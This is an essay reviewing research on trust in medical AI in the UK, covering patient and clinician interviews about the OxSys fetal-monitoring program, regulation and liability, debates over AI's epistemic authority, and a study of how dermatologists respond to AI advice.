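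Most interviewees expected patients to accept the software if a doctor they trusted was using it. This suggests an answer to the 2020 puzzle. Patients would still be trusting the doctor's skill, which would now include knowing when the software is likely to be wrong. However, the interviewees were professionals guessing what patients would think. Many had an interest in presenting the technology as trustworthy, although the clinicians had an opposite interest in saying it would always need a doctor.

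To learn patients' own views, Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed 17 parents in England who were pregnant or had given birth in the previous two years. They asked about OxSys, a program that Oxford researchers are developing from the records of nearly 100,000 births. It analyses cardiotocography (CTG), the continuous recording of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, and estimates the baby's risk of serious harm during labour. Experts often disagree about these recordings and sometimes contradict their own earlier readings. The interviewer at first described the program only vaguely, to see which questions the parents would raise on their own.

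Nearly all the parents associated universities with public benefit and companies with profit. Several worried that the data might not represent Black and minority ethnic mothers, who have worse outcomes in childbirth. One parent, whom the researchers call Taylor, pointed out that a university's data could be just as unrepresentative as a company's. The parents overwhelmingly said they would trust the clinician over the program if the two disagreed. One thought the program might mistake nerves for distress.

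They did not think human judgement was always better, though. Jennifer, who had been given different advice each day depending on who was on duty, liked the idea of an assessment based on data. In Taylor's worst experience, a consultant who had never met Taylor insisted on an induction, although the registrars had found Taylor's alternative reasonable. Taylor wanted someone who would listen and explain, and having a human in charge had not guaranteed that.

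None of the parents had used OxSys, so they were imagining what they would want. They were also speaking to a researcher from the university that was building it, which makes the interviews a poor test of whether people prefer university developers. Dlugatch and colleagues concede that their volunteers may have favoured public institutions, but cite other research with the same finding. They did not record the parents' ethnicity, so they could not check whether those most at risk from unrepresentative data had different views.

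### What later studies add

*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with 18 Norwegian men with prostate cancer whose diagnosis had involved an AI tool that analyses MRI scans. Their answers were much as the geneticists had predicted. "It really comes down to trust in the person," one said. The men didn't need to understand the software as long as a doctor could explain it and vouch for it.

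The men also wanted someone to hold responsible, and would forgive a doctor's mistake sooner than a machine's. But they did not want doctors to simply overrule the software. One imagined a doctor dismissing an AI warning that later proved correct, and said this would damage trust in the health system.

These interviews are better evidence about patients than the geneticists' guesses. But the men had all agreed to the use of AI, and several had little idea what it was or how it had contributed to their diagnosis. They mainly trusted Norwegian doctors, so their confidence reflects the software's quality only as well as those doctors judge it. Berger and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of prostate cancer patients would accept a decision by AI alone if it had been shown to outperform radiologists. Patients may therefore want less human oversight as the evidence for the software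 improves.

Not everyone prefers public developers either. In the Welsh focus groups behind *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, one member of the public said innovation was "not going to happen inside the NHS", and a health professional thought private companies could pay for better staff. But *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports that people have become less willing to share their health data with companies, partly because of well-known data breaches.

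People can think that companies build better software and still not want them to police themselves. In *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025), members of the public thought responsibility for preventing harm from medical AI was shared but lay mainly with regulators. This is close to what the Kerasidous had proposed four years earlier. Focus groups and interviews are good for learning people's reasons, but they can't show how many people in the country share them.

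### Does the UK have the rules that reliance needs?

Some of the parents assumed that the NHS would use a tool only if it had been shown to work. One added that this was "maybe naively" trusting.

Sometimes the assumption is correct. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, assessed AI software for chest X-rays in people whose GPs suspected lung cancer. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that NICE found too little evidence to justify routine use and asked for research on patients' perceptions as well as on accuracy and cost.

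General practice is much less orderly. In a survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, 28 per cent of GPs said they used AI at work. Many surgeries have to decide for themselves which tools to use, and guidance from local NHS bodies is patchy, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. Patients at these surgeries can't assume that anyone outside the surgery has approved the tools it uses.

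The law on liability is also unsettled. Researchers at the University of York warn in a white paper that product liability law is hard to apply to AI tools, and that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking all the blame for harm that the software largely caused. This would undermine reliance in the Kerasidous' sense, because a company that isn't held liable for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

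It is also often unclear who is in charge. *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* describes how people involved with the NHS AI Lab, a national programme to bring AI into the health service, were unsure how responsibilities were divided between organisations, which led to duplicated work and delay. In *Beyond techno-optimism*, Morley, Kerasidou and colleagues (2025) criticise a decade of government policy papers that promised benefits for the NHS. They argue that the NHS needs but lacks a plan covering AI from development to deployment. In *AI and the NHS*, Morley calls for policy that also covers medical device law, liability law and comprehensive monitoring of products already in use.

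The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has made progress on part of this. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it tests AI devices with developers to find where the existing rules don't fit. This is a sensible way to improve the rules, but it also suggests that the MHRA doesn't consider the present ones sufficient. For now, patients have good reason to rely on some tools and not others, but they have little way of telling which tools are reliable.

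Researchers could test whether patients' trust in a medical AI tool depends on its quality, though no experiment can decide whether Hatherley or Starke is using the word "trust" correctly. They could describe two tools to patients, one with strong independent test results and a developer who is legally liable for faults, the other with neither, and have a doctor recommend both equally warmly. If patients accepted both equally often, the doctor's recommendation would be leading them to trust the weaker tool without good reason, and the Kerasidous' case for putting enforceable law first would be much stronger. If patients clearly preferred the better tool, encouraging them to trust AI would do less harm.

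The claim that trust can grow out of reliance needs a longer study. Researchers could survey patients before and after a country makes AI developers liable for faults, and compare the results with a similar country that has only a voluntary code. They would need to ask about the companies' motives as well as the safety of their products, since people may come to rely on a company completely without thinking it cares about them.

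## When should clinicians defer to AI?

A GP who can't interpret a brain scan should generally accept a specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more about scans and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, apply the same reasoning to software. If a system is more accurate and reliable than the specialist and draws on more information, the specialist should accept its reading too. Over many patients, doctors who ignored such a system would miss more disease.

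Bjerring and Busch treat this duty as a working assumption about future systems, and they allow that other considerations can override it. The early results they cite are mixed. In one very small study, a program correctly distinguished returning brain tumours from radiation damage in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists got seven and eight right. In a larger study of eye disease, software made the wrong referral recommendation 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the two best retina specialists. That gap shrank considerably when the specialists could also see the patient's history and notes, as they would in a clinic.

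A common complaint about medical AI is that nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. The philosopher Alex John London replies that doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure how it works, and they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues against straightforward use of opaque AI but calls London's point the best objection to its argument.

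London also thinks that explanations can mislead. As *The Deception of Certainty* reports, he points to treatments based on causal theories that later turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for example, because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

### Does authority come from medicine's method?

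The main reply from Ethox depends on Popowicz's (2021) account of what makes a doctor an authority. In *Doctor Knows Best*, he describes seeing a dermatologist about a spreading rash and suggesting that a new mattress had caused it. The dermatologist said, "Forget about the mattress," and Popowicz did. Popowicz argues that the dermatologist could rule out the idea because the dermatologist knew how to conduct a medical inquiry and his patient did not. Such an authority can tell others what counts as a good reason and how strong the evidence is. Patients can still offer their own reasons, which the authority helps to weigh.

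This places authority in the practice of medicine, which individual doctors share in by learning its methods. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, then compare those methods with machine learning. Medicine involves forming hypotheses about causes and testing them against evidence, whereas machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations and needs no theory of the disease. Since the goal of medicine is to explain why something happens as well as predict what will happen, they conclude that AI can't be an authority in medicine and should remain one of the doctor's tools.

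Correlations in medical records can mislead, as Rich Caruana and colleagues found with a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Those patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score could have killed them.

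The argument is much weaker against a tool that has passed a good trial. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves note that evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach today, ranks randomised trials and meta-analyses highest as evidence and reasoning about mechanisms lowest. A trial can show that lithium causes patients to improve without showing how. Similarly, a trial could show that using an AI tool reduces deaths, even if the tool itself had only found correlations. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) uses the term "Validation View" for the position that clinicians may use an opaque tool if it has met the standards that medicine sets for drugs and devices.

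Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply to London that medicine tries to close the gaps in its causal knowledge, and that accepting something merely because it works is a practical decision, not a reason to think it true. The first point is fair, since researchers still want to know how lithium works, but the second seems wrong for diagnosis. If a program has correctly read 95 of the last 100 similar scans, that is a reason to believe its next reading as well as to act on it.

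Popowicz's account doesn't clearly exclude AI either. He bases authority on taking part in a practice that is good at finding answers, and a well-tested program could contribute to such a practice. Unlike his dermatologist, a program that only labels scans can't tell a patient which reasons are worth considering. But Kerasidou and Kerasidou are discussing machine learning in general, and language models can give causal reasons. For example, a model might generate a warning that a drug will build up in a patient's body because their kidneys are failing, which a doctor can check against pharmacology.

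Holm reports a worry that the explanations software produces after the fact may not be the real reasons for its output. This matters a lot to anyone trying to predict when the software will fail, but less to a doctor who can confirm that the explanation is medically sound.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori argue that AI could be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" may overlap. Their view fits a well-tested AI scan reader better than the claim that it must be only a tool. A radiologist could defer to it about whether a shadow is a tumour and still decide with the patient what to do next.

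### What a risk score leaves open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool reads the CTG traces from 10,000 births in which 50 babies are in danger. It catches 30 of them and misses 20. It also raises false alarms for 995 of the 9,950 babies who are fine. Only 30 of its 1,025 alarms, or about 3 per cent, are real.

An obstetrician can't use a single accuracy figure to decide whether to defer to this tool. It is right in about 90 per cent of births, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 per cent and would miss every baby in danger. The tool is still useful, because a baby's risk after an alarm is about six times the average. But if staff performed a caesarean after every alarm, they would operate on 33 women whose babies were fine for each woman whose baby was in danger.

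Whether a 3 per cent risk justifies surgery depends on how serious the harm would be, how risky the operation is, and what the mother wants. One woman might want a caesarean immediately, while another might prefer to wait for a further test. Holm argues that, for the same reason, no prediction can settle a treatment decision, however accurate it is.

Holm also discusses a case from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a patient with breast cancer. The doctor can tell her the likely side effects but can't explain why the system predicts that this treatment will work better than the others, so the patient would have to make a life-changing choice without the information she most needs. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who meets the duty to follow the better system may violate patient-centred care.

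In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) draws on Watson for Oncology's treatment rankings to warn of a new paternalism, and worries that the value judgements behind them are covert as well as fixed. Patients can refuse a recommended treatment, but they can't object to a value judgement that nobody has told them about, and a busy doctor may discuss only the options at the top of the list. McDougall also thinks software could support shared decisions if it asked patients about their goals and ranked treatments accordingly. It might do better than a doctor who guesses what the patient wants.

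Developers might hope to avoid some of these problems by making software follow clinical guidelines, which summarise the best available evidence. In *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) examine a strict version of this idea, in which the system cannot depart from the guidelines. This has some appeal because it could prevent errors such as recommending penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

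Pardoux and Kerasidou reject requiring AI systems to follow clinical guidelines, because guidelines are recommendations and good doctors sometimes have reason to depart from them. Guidelines often don't cover patients with several conditions, for whom the standard treatment of one illness may make another worse. Guidelines also change, so developers would have to keep every installed system up to date. Training a system only on cases where doctors had followed the guidelines would not guarantee compliance, and Pardoux and Kerasidou know of no database of such cases.

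They propose applying compliance to the whole decision-making process, including clinicians' own judgement about what information they need. This is sensible but rather general. A hard block seems right for a known penicillin allergy, and in less clear-cut cases a warning that the software has departed from a guideline would probably be enough.

### Who answers for the decision?

Angeliki Kerasidou's 2020 article in the *Bulletin* raised two worries about responsibility. When something goes wrong, the blame could fall on the clinician, the developer, the data supplier or the health system that adopted the tool, and it is unclear which, regardless of whether the clinician followed the software or overrode it. She also doubted that clinicians would feel confident enough to override it. If a hospital brings in a machine because it makes better decisions than people, clinicians will find it hard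 to disagree with it.

Deciding when to defer to AI is hard in maternity care. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024), Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys, the CTG program the researchers had also discussed with parents. Obstetrics accounts for a considerable share of the cost of medical lawsuits in the UK, and some interviewees said fear of being sued made them cautious. "I don't want low risk, I want none," one obstetrician said. A doctor who feels that way would find it hard to ignore an alarm with a 3 per cent chance of being real.

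Even so, the interviewees expected to remain responsible. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" No interviewee raised the worry that AI would replace them.

Most of all, the clinicians wanted accurate and fast risk assessments. "It's all about accuracy," said one obstetrician, although another asked the more useful question of how often the program caught babies short of oxygen and how often it raised false alarms. Several wanted the program to take account of the individual woman, for example by combining the baby's heart rate with the mother's temperature and the progress of her labour in one score. A midwife said technology can't notice "something slightly different about a person", an ability she thought came from getting to know the woman.

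They also wanted to know how and on which women the developers had tested the program, and when it didn't work. Unlike the parents, they cared little whether a university or a company had built it, as long as it worked. Some thought a university's name might reassure patients.

Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians want to rely on the tool while keeping their own epistemic authority. That is a fair summary of what the clinicians said, but none of them had used OxSys. A tired midwife who sees a red warning at four in the morning may behave differently, and Dlugatch and colleagues accept that clinicians' attitudes could change once the tools are in place.

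They also ask how well people who are not AI experts can judge these systems. A midwife who can read a trial report can't be expected to find a fault in a neural network. After the interviews, the OxSys team discussed calling the program "decision support" instead of "AI", because "AI" might suggest a machine acting on its own. Clinicians who had asked for transparency might object to that change.

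Clinicians who keep responsibility for a decision still have to work out what to do when the software disagrees with them. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor would rather monitor the patient without them, and clinical guidelines don't settle the matter. The patient is stable and worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

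Pozzi and colleagues reject three policies as general rules: always deferring to the program, always overruling it, and asking a second doctor. A doctor who always deferred would give too little weight to what the patient had said, while always overruling the program would lose what it had learned from similar patients. A second doctor could help but might have the same blind spots as the first. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the doctor and the program could both be wrong, or both partly right.

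They think disagreement can be useful, which seems right. The doctor could check whether the program had taken the earlier bleeding into account. If it had not, the doctor would have a good reason to discount its advice. If it had, the remaining question would be how to weigh the danger of the clot against the danger of another bleed, and the patient should have a large say in that.

### How doctors use good and bad advice

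The case for letting doctors override software depends on their ability to tell good advice from bad. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this ability in 223 dermatologists. Each judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's judgement and could revise their own. The researchers had planted errors in five of the 24 AI judgements and told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate.

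In 1,384 cases a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The dermatologist changed to the correct answer in 139 of them (10 per cent). In another 569 cases the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86 per cent). The doctors were good at resisting bad advice, but mainly because they resisted nearly all advice. They gave up a right answer in 14 per cent of those 569 cases, slightly more often than they accepted a correction when the AI was right.

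The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65 per cent. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79 per cent. The result on this task challenges the view that a human check always makes AI safer.

This doesn't prove that dermatologists should defer to AI in their clinics. The researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to advice, not how good real software is. The doctors also couldn't examine a patient or order a biopsy. The strict scoring counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were probably sensible expressions of doubt. It was also easier to move out of the correct range than into it.

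Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists with more trust in the system accepted more of its advice, both good and bad. Telling doctors to trust AI would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. It would be more useful to tell them which kinds of lesion the software tends to get wrong. More experienced doctors relied on the AI less, but their benefit from it was not significantly different.

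### When the software decides alone

Some AI tools work without a clinician who could override them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. Kerasidou and Kerasidou noted in 2025 that NICE in the UK had recently approved an AI system for detecting skin cancer that can also work autonomously. They took this as a sign that people still see AI as comparable to human professionals.

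With such a system, the hospital decides to defer before any patient arrives. The important choices are which patients the system may assess, how certain a result must be before the system sends someone home, and who looks for the cancers it misses. Doctors should help make these choices, and their medical knowledge would be more useful there than in overruling individual results they haven't seen.

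Autonomous use also makes it more important to preserve doctors' skills. If software clears most of the harmless moles, trainees will see fewer of them and may become worse at recognising them. The hospital would then depend more on the software while its staff became less able to notice a fault. Doctors who use AI as an assistant could also lose practice if they stopped forming their own view first. Asking them to record a judgement before they see the software's answer, as Küper and colleagues did, would help keep them in practice, but it would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

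Trials could settle much of the dispute over diagnosis by comparing clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together on the same kind of patient. For skin cancer, researchers would give doctors the notes and examinations they normally have, and count missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies over several years. They could also test the doctors without the software once a year to see whether their skills had declined. If AI alone did best, it would be hard to justify letting doctors overrule it on that diagnosis without a specific reason. If doctors with AI did best, the case for keeping it as a tool would be strong.

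Kerasidou and Kerasidou also ask whether patients would be satisfied with a diagnosis based only on patterns in data. Researchers could test this by offering patients a choice between a more accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain and a less accurate one that a doctor can explain, and varying the difference in accuracy. People would probably give up little accuracy to have a skin biopsy explained, but perhaps rather more to have a recommendation to remove both breasts explained.
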